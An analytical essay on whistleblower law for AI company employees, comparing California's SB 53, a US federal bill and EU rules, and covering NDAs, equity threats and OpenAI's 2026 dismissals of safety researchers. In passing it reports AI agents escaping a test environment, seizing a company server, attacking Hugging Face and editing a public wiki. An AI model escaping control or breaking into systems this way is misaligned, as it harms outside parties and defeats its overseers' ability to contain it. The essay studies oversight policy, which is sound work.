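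A "good faith" standard is easier to meet than a "reasonable cause" standard because it requires only that the speaker be honest. California's SB 53 uses both. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that an employee may use the company's anonymous reporting channel in good faith, but if the company identifies and punishes them, they can sue under SB 53 only if they also had reasonable cause for their belief.

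### When the danger breaks no law

Many whistleblower laws protect only people who report lawbreaking. This works reasonably well in banking or food safety, where decades of rules cover most of the ways a company can hurt someone. But an AI company can create a danger that lawmakers have not anticipated, and these laws may not protect an employee who reports it.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) uses the Hugging Face attack to illustrate the problem. It is unclear whether American law would have protected an OpenAI employee who saw beforehand that agents could get out of the test environment and told a government body. The agents had not yet broken in anywhere, and running a risky test is not in itself a crime. The employee would have had a stronger legal position after the attack, but the warning would have been much less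 useful by then.

The engineer in the Medicare example could at least report a break-in. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports to a government agency what they reasonably believe is a violation of law, and an engineer might well believe that entering a government computer is a crime. Lawyers are less sure that it is a crime when an AI agent acts by itself. A court might accept the engineer's belief as reasonable, but few people would want to risk their job on that.

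Legislators can avoid this problem by also protecting reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public. Sayidali and colleagues note that US government employees have had such protection for decades, and that courts have not required them to wait for a catastrophe before speaking up. Private companies can fairly object that an employee who loses an argument about a product launch could take confidential material to the authorities and call the launch a danger. But the words "substantial and specific" should exclude reports based on general unease, and officials, unlike newspapers, can keep trade secrets confidential. Some weak reports would still get through, as they would under any rule that lets people give warning before harm is done.

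### Three regimes compared

The table draws on the California Labor Code as published by FindLaw, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), and the European Union's Whistleblower Directive (*Directive (EU) 2019/1937*). Article 87 of the *EU AI Act* applies the directive to people who report breaches of that Act.

| | California (SB 53) | US federal bill (S. 1792) | EU (Whistleblower Directive and AI Act) |
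|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Not law; referred to committee in May 2025 | Covers breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026 |
| Speaker | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents; other employees for lawbreaking only | Current and former employees and contractors | Anyone who learned of the breach through work, including contractors, former staff, board members and job applicants |
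| Content | Danger from a catastrophic risk; violations of SB 53 | Violations of federal law involving AI; failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger; security lapses that could let someone steal a model | Actual or very likely breaches, and attempts to conceal them |
| Belief | Reasonable cause | Reasonable belief | Reasonable grounds at the time of the report |
| Recipient | State Attorney General, a federal authority, managers, colleagues with power to investigate | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, colleagues with power to act | The company's own channel, national authorities, EU bodies such as the AI Office |
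| Press or public | Not protected | Not protected | Protected under certain conditions |
| Remedy | Court order against retaliation; legal fees; other Labor Code remedies | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages | Presumption of retaliation, interim relief, full compensation |

SB 53 protects "covered employees" who report a catastrophic danger even if it breaks no law, but it protects other employees only when they report lawbreaking. The definitions on FindLaw limit covered employees to those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI expects this group to include most staff whose work relates to AI safety, and possibly everyone in information security, but a court could limit it to a few specialists in catastrophic risk. An infrastructure engineer who saw in July that agents had taken over OpenAI's Artifactory server would have had to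 guess whether they were a covered employee.

Contractors belong to neither group, although developers often hire them to test models for safety. Early drafts mentioned contractors, according to San Francisco Public Press, which describes the final protections as much narrower than they look. A reported danger must also meet SB 53's high threshold for a catastrophe, whereas New York's ordinary whistleblower law protects reports of significant harm to even one person.

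The more useful part of SB 53 may be its protection for reporting violations of SB 53 itself, which any employee can use. LawAI's examples include a company's failure to report a critical safety incident, a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and a failure to follow its own published safety framework. So if a developer promises in its framework to report near misses, it becomes safer for staff to reveal that it hasn't. These protections apply only if the employer is a frontier developer. In January 2026 LawAI could find only two companies publicly known to have passed the law's training threshold, OpenAI and xAI. Employees elsewhere may not know whether the law applies to their employer.

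The federal bill covers more people and sets no minimum number of casualties. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced it in May 2025. By June 2026 it had not moved past committee referral, according to LegisLetter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a page that tracks the bill. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. A discussion draft from Rep. Obernolte's office, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, also contains a section against retaliation. In August Sayidali and colleagues urged Congress to improve these proposals before passing them.

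Under S. 1792, an employee may report a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, rather than the danger itself. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of the bill, argues that this wording forces the whistleblower to establish both the danger and the inadequate response, and lets the employer cite any response, however cosmetic, as a defence. For example, after agents seized the Artifactory server, OpenAI took it offline and told its maker about the flaw before resuming evaluations. A company lawyer could call that an appropriate response, though agents were back on the internet within days. The bill reduces the problem by requiring only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate. Still, deleting the phrase would be simpler than waiting for courts to interpret it.

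The bill's definition of a security vulnerability covers lapses that could let "a person" acquire advanced AI technology, which includes a spy stealing a model's weights but not a model copying itself out of the company's systems.

The EU's rules protect the widest range of people, including colleagues and relatives who might suffer for the whistleblower's actions. They cover only breaches of EU law, but these include conduct that defeats a rule's purpose without technically violating it. They also protect people who reasonably but mistakenly believe the law covers what they report. That could help someone reporting on an unreleased prototype, which may fall outside the AI Act.

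The directive's protections did not automatically cover reports about the AI Act until 2 August 2026, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* confirms that this summer's amendments to the Act left that general start date unchanged. The AI Office accepts reports from anyone professionally connected to a developer, but an engineer in San Francisco with an American contract would probably struggle to enforce a European ban on retaliation.

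### Telling the public, or the victim

In the EU, a whistleblower who goes public keeps their protection if they first reported to an authority and it took no appropriate action in time, usually three months. They can skip that step if they reasonably believe there is an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest". They can also skip it if an official report would probably lead to retaliation or achieve nothing, for example because somebody might destroy the evidence.

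Reporting only to one's own company does not meet the condition about inaction. The OpenAI employees who spoke to Reuters about the German wiki might therefore not have been protected even under European law. The agents had stopped editing the wiki by then, so the danger was hardly imminent, and nobody has reported that the employees went to a regulator first. Some EU countries have separate laws that protect people who talk to the press.

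Advocates of stronger American laws disagree on whether to copy the EU's protection for public disclosure. In their guide, Ganz and Koch advise against it because no US law has protected employees who go straight to the public. In an analysis published the same month, Gitau and colleagues, including Ganz and Koch, recommend protecting public disclosure when other channels have failed, would be futile, or are too slow for an imminent danger. Their version is looser than the EU's because an unanswered internal report would be enough to qualify for protection. The two recommendations seem to differ over what legislators will accept, not over principle.

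The argument for protecting public disclosure is that officials can be slow, ignorant or too close to the company. Without protection, an employee whom a regulator ignores must either drop the matter or go public and risk the consequences. On the other hand, nobody can take back a published transcript that contains a working attack method or somebody's private data, and an employee may misjudge the danger. The EU's conditions deal with these problems fairly well for slow-moving dangers, but they are less helpful to a worker who has to judge within an hour whether a danger is "imminent".

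None of the three regimes clearly protects the most obviously useful disclosure, which is privately warning an organisation whose systems an agent has broken into. Hugging Face is not a regulator, and telling its security team is not publication. Services Australia is a government agency, but SB 53 lists only the state Attorney General and federal authorities as outside recipients. An employee could tell an authority instead, but would have to rely on it to pass the warning on.

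### How a working channel handles a report

A legal right to report is of little use if the report goes to an inbox that somebody checks only once a day. The EU's directive and the AI Office's channel are the most detailed models available for how an authority should handle reports.

The directive requires authorities to accept written and spoken reports and to have trained staff to handle them. If a report reaches the wrong official, that official must forward it unaltered and keep the whistleblower's identity secret. Many people will need advice before they report, because they aren't sure whether what they saw was serious or whether the law protects them. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that Koch runs, lets insiders ask independent experts questions anonymously and without revealing confidential information.

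The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets people send documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox without giving their name. LawAI found that California's channels to the Attorney General and the emergency office have no equivalent guarantee. Even without a name, managers can guess who talked if an official asks the company about a test run that only six or so people know about. The directive forbids authorities to reveal details from which anyone could deduce the whistleblower's identity. An authority could comply by asking for a month of records instead of the records from one run.

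Transferring the evidence is also risky because transcripts of a break-in may contain stolen passwords and attack methods, so the authority needs encryption and strict limits on which staff can open them. Whistleblowers in the EU are not liable for how they obtained information unless obtaining it was a crime in its own right, as breaking into a colleague's account would be. Often they do not need to copy anything, because a date, the name of the system and the location of the log may be enough if the authority can then demand the records itself.

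Technical triage means deciding which reports are credible and urgent. For an agent incident, that requires someone who can read a transcript and tell an escape from an authorised test. Ganz and Koch want every agency that receives AI reports to have this expertise. For comparison, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year. Critics say only 30 to 50 staff sift them, or roughly 500 to 830 tips per person. An AI office would cover far fewer companies, but each report might take longer to understand.

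Feedback keeps people from concluding that nobody is listening. The AI Office aims to confirm receipt within seven working days, to decide within fourteen whether the case falls within its remit, and to report on follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases. These deadlines are reasonable for a report that a company has been misleading regulators for a year, but too slow for one about an agent that is still running. If someone had reported the Artifactory takeover on 5 July, a confirmation sent on the last permitted day would have arrived on 14 July, the day after the attack on Hugging Face ended. The directive lets countries tell their authorities to prioritise serious breaches when they receive many reports, but an AI channel would also need an emergency line.

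What a report can achieve depends on the recipient's powers. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines since 2 August 2026. LawAI writes that California's emergency office has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law. A covered employee could therefore make a protected report about a catastrophic but lawful danger to an official who has little power to address it.

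SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel. The company must update the whistleblower every month and share reports with its officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any officer or director whom the whistleblower accuses. The statute does not specify who should run the channel. Ganz and Koch would put the board in charge, because in-house lawyers owe loyalty to the company and an executive might be the subject of the complaint.

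### What thirty earlier cases show

Much of the debate about whistleblowing relies on anecdotes. For *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) instead took a random sample of 30 cases from lists of notable whistleblowers compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American nonprofit. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. For each, they used interviews, news reports and academic work to fill in 58 fields about the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing and what happened next.

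| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Worked for the organisation responsible | At least 90% |
| Had a moral motive, alone or with others | At least 87% |
| Had a grudge among their motives | At least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Made their first report outside the organisation | 50% |
| Made their last report outside the organisation | At least 83% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
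| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Lost their job unjustly | 20–30% |
| Saw their career suffer | 43–57% |
| Had to overcome fear of retaliation | 43–83% |
| Had to overcome doubt that anyone would act | 40–83% |

The ranges reflect missing information. The lower figure counts every unclear case as a "no" and the higher figure counts it as a "yes".

Half of the whistleblowers went to their own organisation first, which suggests that companies often get a chance to fix the problem. Most of those whistleblowers later went outside. At least ten of the 30 held a grudge. A law that required pure intentions would have given their employers an easy defence, which supports Ganz and Koch's view that the law should ignore motives. Doubt that anyone would act deterred people about as often as fear of punishment did, so a reporting channel where someone replies may matter as much as a ban on retaliation.

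The sample has serious limits, most of which Beri and Baker acknowledge. It includes only people who spoke up and succeeded, so it can't show how many others stayed silent or how many of those a better law would have persuaded to speak. Famous cases are also less likely to be anonymous, which probably explains the low figure for anonymity. With 30 cases, random error alone could move a figure such as 57% up or down by about 18 percentage points.

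These cases also unfolded more slowly than agent incidents. Where Beri and Baker could date continuing wrongdoing, it typically lasted about three years, and most whistleblowers first reported it within a year of discovering it. The attack on Hugging Face took six days. Whistleblowing is therefore unlikely to stop an attack in progress. It is better suited to revealing habits, such as leaving alerts unread, making fixes that don't work, or recording incidents without disclosing them to anyone outside the company.

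Beri and Baker's ten recommendations include a ban on retaliation, witness protection for people who receive threats of violence, anonymous reporting, an adviser for people who are unsure whether to report, and enough staff to process the reports. Four of the 30 whistleblowers received death threats, which supports the recommendation for witness protection.

### Speech that is part of the job

Ganz and Koch's guide, published in July 2026, proposes more changes. These would protect reports of serious danger whatever the cause, rather than only the scenarios SB 53 lists. They would also cover contractors, board members and the staff of outside evaluators, who often have no contract with the developer they are testing. Fines for retaliation would rise with a company's revenue, and individual managers could face criminal charges. California's current fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per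 violation, which is negligible for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, though an employee can also sue for damages.

The guide's most AI-specific recommendation is that laws explicitly protect "duty speech", meaning statements that employees make as part of their normal work. A red-teamer's job is to attack a model and record what goes wrong. If the company fires them over an alarming report, it can argue that they were doing their job, not whistleblowing. SB 53 doesn't mention duty speech, but the employees it covers are by definition people whose job is to deal with risk. If a court excluded duty speech, they would have little protection for warning their own managers.

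The proposal has a drawback when combined with another of the guide's ideas, a presumption that any punishment within 90 days of a protected report is retaliation. Someone who files risk reports every week would always be within 90 days of the last one. Whenever the company dismissed a safety researcher, even for bad work, it would have to rebut the presumption with evidence of its real reasons. That burden has some justification, because safety researchers are the people whose dismissal deserves the most scrutiny. But legislators might reasonably limit the presumption to reports that go beyond the employee's usual routine.

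Ganz and Koch helped write the guide, the analysis of the federal bill and the article by Sayidali and colleagues, so these are not three independent endorsements. Companies have published much less on the details of these laws, so the debate is rather one-sided.

### Paying whistleblowers

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Its programme recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. Beri and Baker want a similar programme for AI, possibly with a higher percentage. The New York City Council is considering a proposal to give whistleblowers part of the fines that AI companies pay, according to ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026).

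The main argument for rewards is that whistleblowing is expensive, since an AI researcher may give up a very well-paid career in a small, close-knit industry. Beri and Baker cite a review of experiments which found that rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing. Money was a motive in 27% of their own cases, even though only four of the 30 people used a legal process that could have paid them. In the earlier numerical example, a small rise in each insider's willingness to report was enough to make the company itself disclose the incident.

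Critics worry that rewards attract false reports. Beri and Baker answer that what matters is how often false reports succeed, because a company that expects fines whatever it does has no reason to obey the law. This is right, but it leaves out the work of reading the reports that fail. In 2024 only 47 people received an award from the SEC. Payment could also "crowd out" conscience, so that people who would have spoken up for free start to see reporting as a transaction. The experimental evidence is mixed. Rewards may also tempt an insider to wait while the violation and the likely fine grow, which would be particularly bad if the violation involved a misbehaving agent.

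Fines under California's SB 53 are too small to fund a tempting reward for whistleblowers. The maximum is $1 million per violation, so a 30% share would be $300,000. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data that put the median engineer's pay at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, so the reward would be little more than half a year's pay. EU fines can be much larger. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million, and a 10 to 30% share would be €30 million to €90 million. But the directive provides for no rewards, only possible financial help during legal proceedings.

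Rewards also don't help someone who reports a danger that breaks no law, because there is no fine to share. They would work best where reporting duties are clear and an insider knows that the company has missed a deadline or filed a false report.

### A warning and a disclosure of evidence

In September 2026, Anthropic engineer Jacob Coxon announced his resignation in a series of social media posts. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Fortune, 2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described his departure as more striking because Anthropic has made responsible development central to its identity and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for mandatory government vetting of advanced models.

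On 5 October Coxon testified before the New York City Council along with former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. He said he thought it "more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs", and that human extinction could follow. He also said the companies had a start-up mentality of moving fast and fixing things later.

The council's speaker, Julie Menin, described the former employees as whistleblowers, but Coxon's forecast is a judgement rather than a disclosure of evidence, and others can check it only by waiting. How much weight it deserves depends on his expertise, what he saw at Anthropic, and why other people with similar access disagree. Giving up a good job suggests that he is sincere, but not that he is right. A disclosure of evidence would let others reach a conclusion without having to trust him. It might include which server agents controlled and on what date,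 which team knew, and where to find the log.

His remark about company culture falls in between. It would become evidence if he gave examples, such as managers approving a test when they knew a safeguard was broken.

Warnings like Coxon's can still draw attention to a subject and help investigators decide where to look. Within days of his posts, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI all said they agreed that AI development needed to slow down. But whistleblower law offers little to people who give such warnings. A general forecast about humanity would probably not count as a "specific" danger, and American law does not protect disclosures to the public. An opinion also usually reveals nothing confidential, so the speaker mainly needs freedom from contracts that forbid criticism.

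Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta also sent representatives to the hearing. They stressed the benefits of their products and their focus on safety, and were open to some of the council's ideas for regulation. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) reported that SpaceXAI had responded to a subpoena but was not expected to send anyone. *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026) reported that Menin asked the four companies to put a number on the worst-case risk and none could. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she didn't know, and that it made no difference whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20% because none was remotely acceptable. Menin called the answer "flippant at best".

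Dwyer had a point, since nobody has a sound method for calculating that number. Menin had asked the companies for a judgement, and they declined to give one. They would have found it harder to avoid questions about evidence, such as how many times each company's agents had left a test environment that year and how long staff took to notice. Dwyer also said that companies should not train models unless they can make an extremely strong case that humans can control them, so the council could have asked to see OpenAI's case.

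Menin invited current and former employees to come forward, publicly or in confidence. Anyone considering this would have needed legal advice. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill lists a city council as a recipient of protected disclosures. California's general law protects statements to a public body that is holding a hearing, but only if they reveal a violation of law, and it is unclear whether a council in another state would count.

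### Anonymous sources in the press

Many insiders skip the legal channels and talk to reporters anonymously. In August, one source told Axios that there was a lot of real concern among researchers after the Hugging Face incident (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). The source also thought the incident had started a broader shift in how AI companies think about scaling safely.

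A remark like that is closer to Coxon's warning than to a disclosure of evidence. Readers learn that researchers were worried, but not how many were or what they had seen themselves.

Suppose instead that an employee told a reporter that an unreleased model had been hard to control in internal tests. That would be a claim about events, for which transcripts and logs should exist. But without dates or details, outsiders couldn't tell whether an agent had taken over a server or merely ignored an instruction in an experiment designed to tempt it.

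Anonymity protects such sources only until someone identifies them. After that, American whistleblower laws would give them little help, and EU law would help only if they had met its conditions for going public. Anonymity also makes their account harder to check. For the German wiki story, Reuters could combine what insiders said with thousands of edits on a public website, and OpenAI confirmed the incident. A test on a company's own servers leaves no such public trace. However, a regulator that reads such a story can ask for the records, and in Europe the AI Office has the power to demand them.

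## Confidentiality agreements, equity and dismissal as obstacles to disclosure

Insiders who talk to reporters anonymously often risk more than publicity. People who join a frontier developer usually promise to keep its information secret and take much of their pay in shares they cannot freely sell. These terms can keep them quiet even where a whistleblower law would eventually protect them. A March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that sweeping confidentiality agreements discourage reporting even when no court would enforce them, because employees don't know they are unenforceable (cited by Sayidali and colleagues).

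### What keeps insiders quiet

The table describes the position in the United States. An insider may face all six obstacles at once.

| Instrument | What it forbids or does | Penalty | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreement (NDA) | Sharing the company's non-public information | Court order, damages, usually dismissal | Whistleblower laws such as SB 53; a securities rule for reports to the SEC; courts' reluctance to let a contract hide a crime |
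| Non-disparagement agreement | Criticising the company, even with public information | Damages; loss of severance pay or, at OpenAI until 2024, a threat to vested equity | The same laws; California also protects talk about unlawful acts at work, such as harassment |
| Threat to vested equity | Raises the price of breaking, or refusing to sign, another agreement | Loss of shares, or of the chance to sell them | Bans on retaliation, though it is unclear how far they cover equity |
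| Arbitration clause | Taking a dispute to open court | A private hearing, usually without a jury | The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, for retaliation claims under that act; the proposed federal AI bill (S. 1792) |
| Trade-secret law | Disclosing valuable information that the company takes reasonable steps to keep secret | Court order; damages, which a court can triple if the disclosure was malicious; prison for theft | A federal immunity for confidential reports of suspected lawbreaking |
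| Dismissal for breach of policy | Whatever the company's rules forbid | Loss of the job, unvested shares and access to the evidence | Bans on retaliation for protected disclosures |

A confidentiality agreement would stop an engineer from publishing a transcript. Under a non-disparagement agreement, a former engineer couldn't even call the company careless based only on its press releases. Companies can usually give a decent reason for keeping secrets, but a contract that forbids criticism based on public information protects only their reputation.

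The threat of losing equity deters disclosure more at AI companies than at most employers. Sayidali and colleagues point out that shares make up much of the pay at many leading developers, but employees often cannot sell them until the company organises a sale. Suppose an insider has $2 million in vested (already earned) shares and sees a 15% chance of losing them by speaking out. The expected loss is $300,000, the same amount the insider would receive if California rewarded whistleblowers with 30% of the largest fine under SB 53. Sayidali and colleagues want the federal bills to name the cancellation of equity as illegal retaliation, because a court might otherwise treat the value of a private company's shares as speculative.

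Dismissal is the simplest of these tools. Most American employers can fire people for any reason the law doesn't specifically forbid, so a company doesn't have to prove that an employee broke a policy unless the employee can connect the dismissal to a protected disclosure, which is hard to do. In January 2026, according to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her dismissal was unrelated to her objections. She denied the discrimination. An arbitration clause can keep such a dispute private and prevent colleagues from learning who was right.

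### Two federal exceptions

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity under federal and state trade-secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They can also include the secret in a court filing made under seal. Employers must mention this immunity in their confidentiality contracts, or refer to a policy that does. An employer cannot claim extra damages or legal fees from an employee it did not notify.

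The immunity covers more recipients than SB 53 does, including local officials such as city council members. But it requires a suspected violation of law, so it does not clearly cover a report about a danger that breaks no law. It also does not address ordinary claims for breach of contract, though a court might well refuse to enforce an NDA against a report of a crime. It does not excuse unlawful ways of getting the information, such as breaking into a restricted folder. An engineer who emailed an Australian agency about a break-in would probably be outside the immunity, because the act appears to cover only American officials.

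SEC Rule 21F-17 prohibits impeding anyone from telling the agency's staff about a possible violation of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce an NDA. Sayidali and colleagues stress that imposing an agreement that bars such reports is also a violation, even if it never stops anyone from reporting. The SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in the 2024 financial year, including one with an $18 million penalty. It has also applied the rule to private companies, so a developer that has not sold shares to the public cannot assume it is exempt.

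The rule covers only reports to the SEC about securities law. An agent's escape onto someone else's server is not in itself a securities violation, though it could become part of one if the company told investors that its agents had never escaped. Sayidali and colleagues want a similar rule in AI law. The current federal bills would make NDAs unenforceable against whistleblowers, which helps people the company has already threatened or sued. A rule against writing NDAs that restrict whistleblowing would also help employees who stay silent because they believe what the contract says.

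### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement that forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. The agreement also forbade them to reveal that it existed. Employees who did not sign could lose their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who worked on governance and forecasting, refused to sign. According to Sayidali and colleagues, he had nearly $2 million at stake.

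OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents that gave OpenAI similar powers and bore his signature. He may not have read every clause, but the case shows how an unusually harsh term can become standard paperwork without any senior executive defending it. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares. It removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and released people from existing ones, except where the company had also promised not to criticise the employee.

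OpenAI may well never have cancelled any shares, but the threat could still have worked, because people who signed had no way of knowing whether the company would carry it out. Publicity rather than a court ended the practice, which became public only because someone was willing to risk losing their shares.

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that anonymous whistleblowers had complained to the SEC that OpenAI's employment, severance and confidentiality agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up any reward for whistleblowing. If so, the agreements would have done what Rule 21F-17 is meant to prevent. OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already changed its exit process. According to Whistleblowers Blog, five senators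 led by Brian Schatz wrote to Altman on 22 July, after the complaint was reported, to ask how OpenAI was keeping its public promises on safety.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

Kokotajlo was one of the 13 current and former employees who signed the "Right to Warn" letter in June 2024. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. The letter, which VentureBeat reprinted in full, asks AI companies to commit to four principles:

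1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested benefits.
2. It will provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let current and former staff raise concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

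An honest company gives up little by accepting the first principle, and OpenAI had conceded most of it before the letter appeared. SB 53 has since made part of the second principle law. It requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel, but the reports go to the company's own managers and directors rather than to an independent organisation.

The fourth principle is much more demanding, because a company that accepts it must tolerate the publication of its secrets. The signatories agreed that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should first use an adequate anonymous process, once one exists. The letter doesn't specify who decides whether a process has failed. If a board carefully considers an employee's warning and rejects it, the employee may feel that the process has failed, while the directors may feel that they have done their job.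 American law does not protect this kind of disclosure, so in the United States the principle depends entirely on companies' willingness to honour it.

### What the companies have promised since

OpenAI published a *Raising Concerns Policy* in October 2024. It explains how staff can report problems, including through an anonymous hotline. In the policy, OpenAI promises not to retaliate against staff who report problems and recognises their right to go to government agencies.

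Anthropic had a smaller version of OpenAI's problem. In July 2024 it acknowledged that some of its past severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses, and said that it would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns. It went further that October, promising in a new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that no such clause would stop people from raising safety concerns publicly or from disclosing that the clause existed. This addresses the most troubling part of OpenAI's old agreements, which was that outsiders could not tell whether a former employee was silent because they had no complaints or because a contract required it.

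Google and Meta publish general codes of conduct that forbid retaliation against people who report misconduct in good faith. As publicly traded companies, they must also have a procedure for accounting complaints. The codes cover many kinds of problems at a large company and contain little guidance for an engineer who has a transcript showing that an AI agent escaped.

SB 53 now backs some of these promises with law. A frontier developer may not adopt a policy or sign a contract that prevents a covered employee from making the disclosures the statute protects. For everything else, staff depend on the company's promises, and a published promise not to retaliate does not settle what counts as retaliation. A company can keep that promise to the letter and still dismiss a critic for breaking its rules on information. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers turned into a dispute about whether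 such a dismissal is retaliation.

### The dismissals of October 2026

The *Wall Street Journal* reported the dismissals on 1 October. Tomek Korbak worked on chain-of-thought monitorability, the extent to which people can follow what a model is doing by reading its written reasoning. He was also METR's technical contact in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Mikita Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, studied misalignment and also took part in that investigation. He was trying to get competing companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable. Jasmine Wang had led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute, and at OpenAI she co-led the work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

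OpenAI said that day that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). On 9 October it added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported. OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several clear violations. But it gave no specific reasons and did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

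Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which relays later reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, traces the investigation to a September article about OpenAI's Astra model. The article described a design that improved the model's performance but made its reasoning harder for people to see, and OpenAI suspected a leak. Its security staff called the three researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, the company found that they had set their chats with him to delete automatically.

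The researchers replied on 8 October with an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny that they were the source of the article about Astra. They add that the leak damaged their own work, since they had been trying to get rival companies to agree on limits to such designs. Otherwise the three have different stories:

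- Korbak says that OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. The letter explains that the investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was still developing its policies as it went along, and that he made every effort to follow the ones in force.
- Balesni says that he worked on the cross-company commitments in coordination with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from documents before he shared them. He believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.
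- Wang says that OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

The letter also mentions a rumour about a "shared board-level memo". The researchers say that OpenAI never raised it with them.

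The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI has not published the messages, the findings of its investigation or the rules it says the researchers broke, so outsiders cannot tell whether the three gave away design details. The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company, but Balesni evidently did share edited documents, so part of the dispute may be about whether what remained in them was confidential. Reasonable people can disagree about that, particularly if the rules were changing.

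The deletion of messages is also weak evidence against the researchers, because many people set Signal to delete messages for privacy. But a company that lets staff discuss sensitive work with outsiders has a legitimate interest in keeping a record of those discussions. Deletion also removes evidence that could have cleared the researchers. Contact with Greenblatt was not improper in itself, because OpenAI had asked Redwood to help analyse the Hugging Face attack, but that request would not have justified discussing the design of a new model with him.

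There is also no proof that OpenAI wanted to punish concern about safety. The researchers' roles and the timing are good reason for suspicion, but safety researchers can also break confidentiality rules. The allegations against Wang, as she describes them, have little to do with outside evaluators. OpenAI may have had a good case against one of the three and a weak case against another, but its joint statement about a breach of trust makes this impossible to judge.

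Neither version gives the researchers clear legal protection. If they shared design details with Greenblatt, SB 53 would not have covered the disclosure, because its list of recipients does not include outside researchers. If they shared nothing confidential, they did not breach an NDA, but OpenAI could probably still dismiss them unless they could show that it was punishing them for a protected report to a manager or an official. Much of what they did with METR and other companies was part of their jobs, and the law is unsettled on whether speech made as part of a job counts as whistleblowing.

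Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar, took up the case on 29 October. According to Constantin, they asked Altman what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that was grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. The answers could show whether the company treats similar conduct consistently. OpenAI had already dismissed a researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

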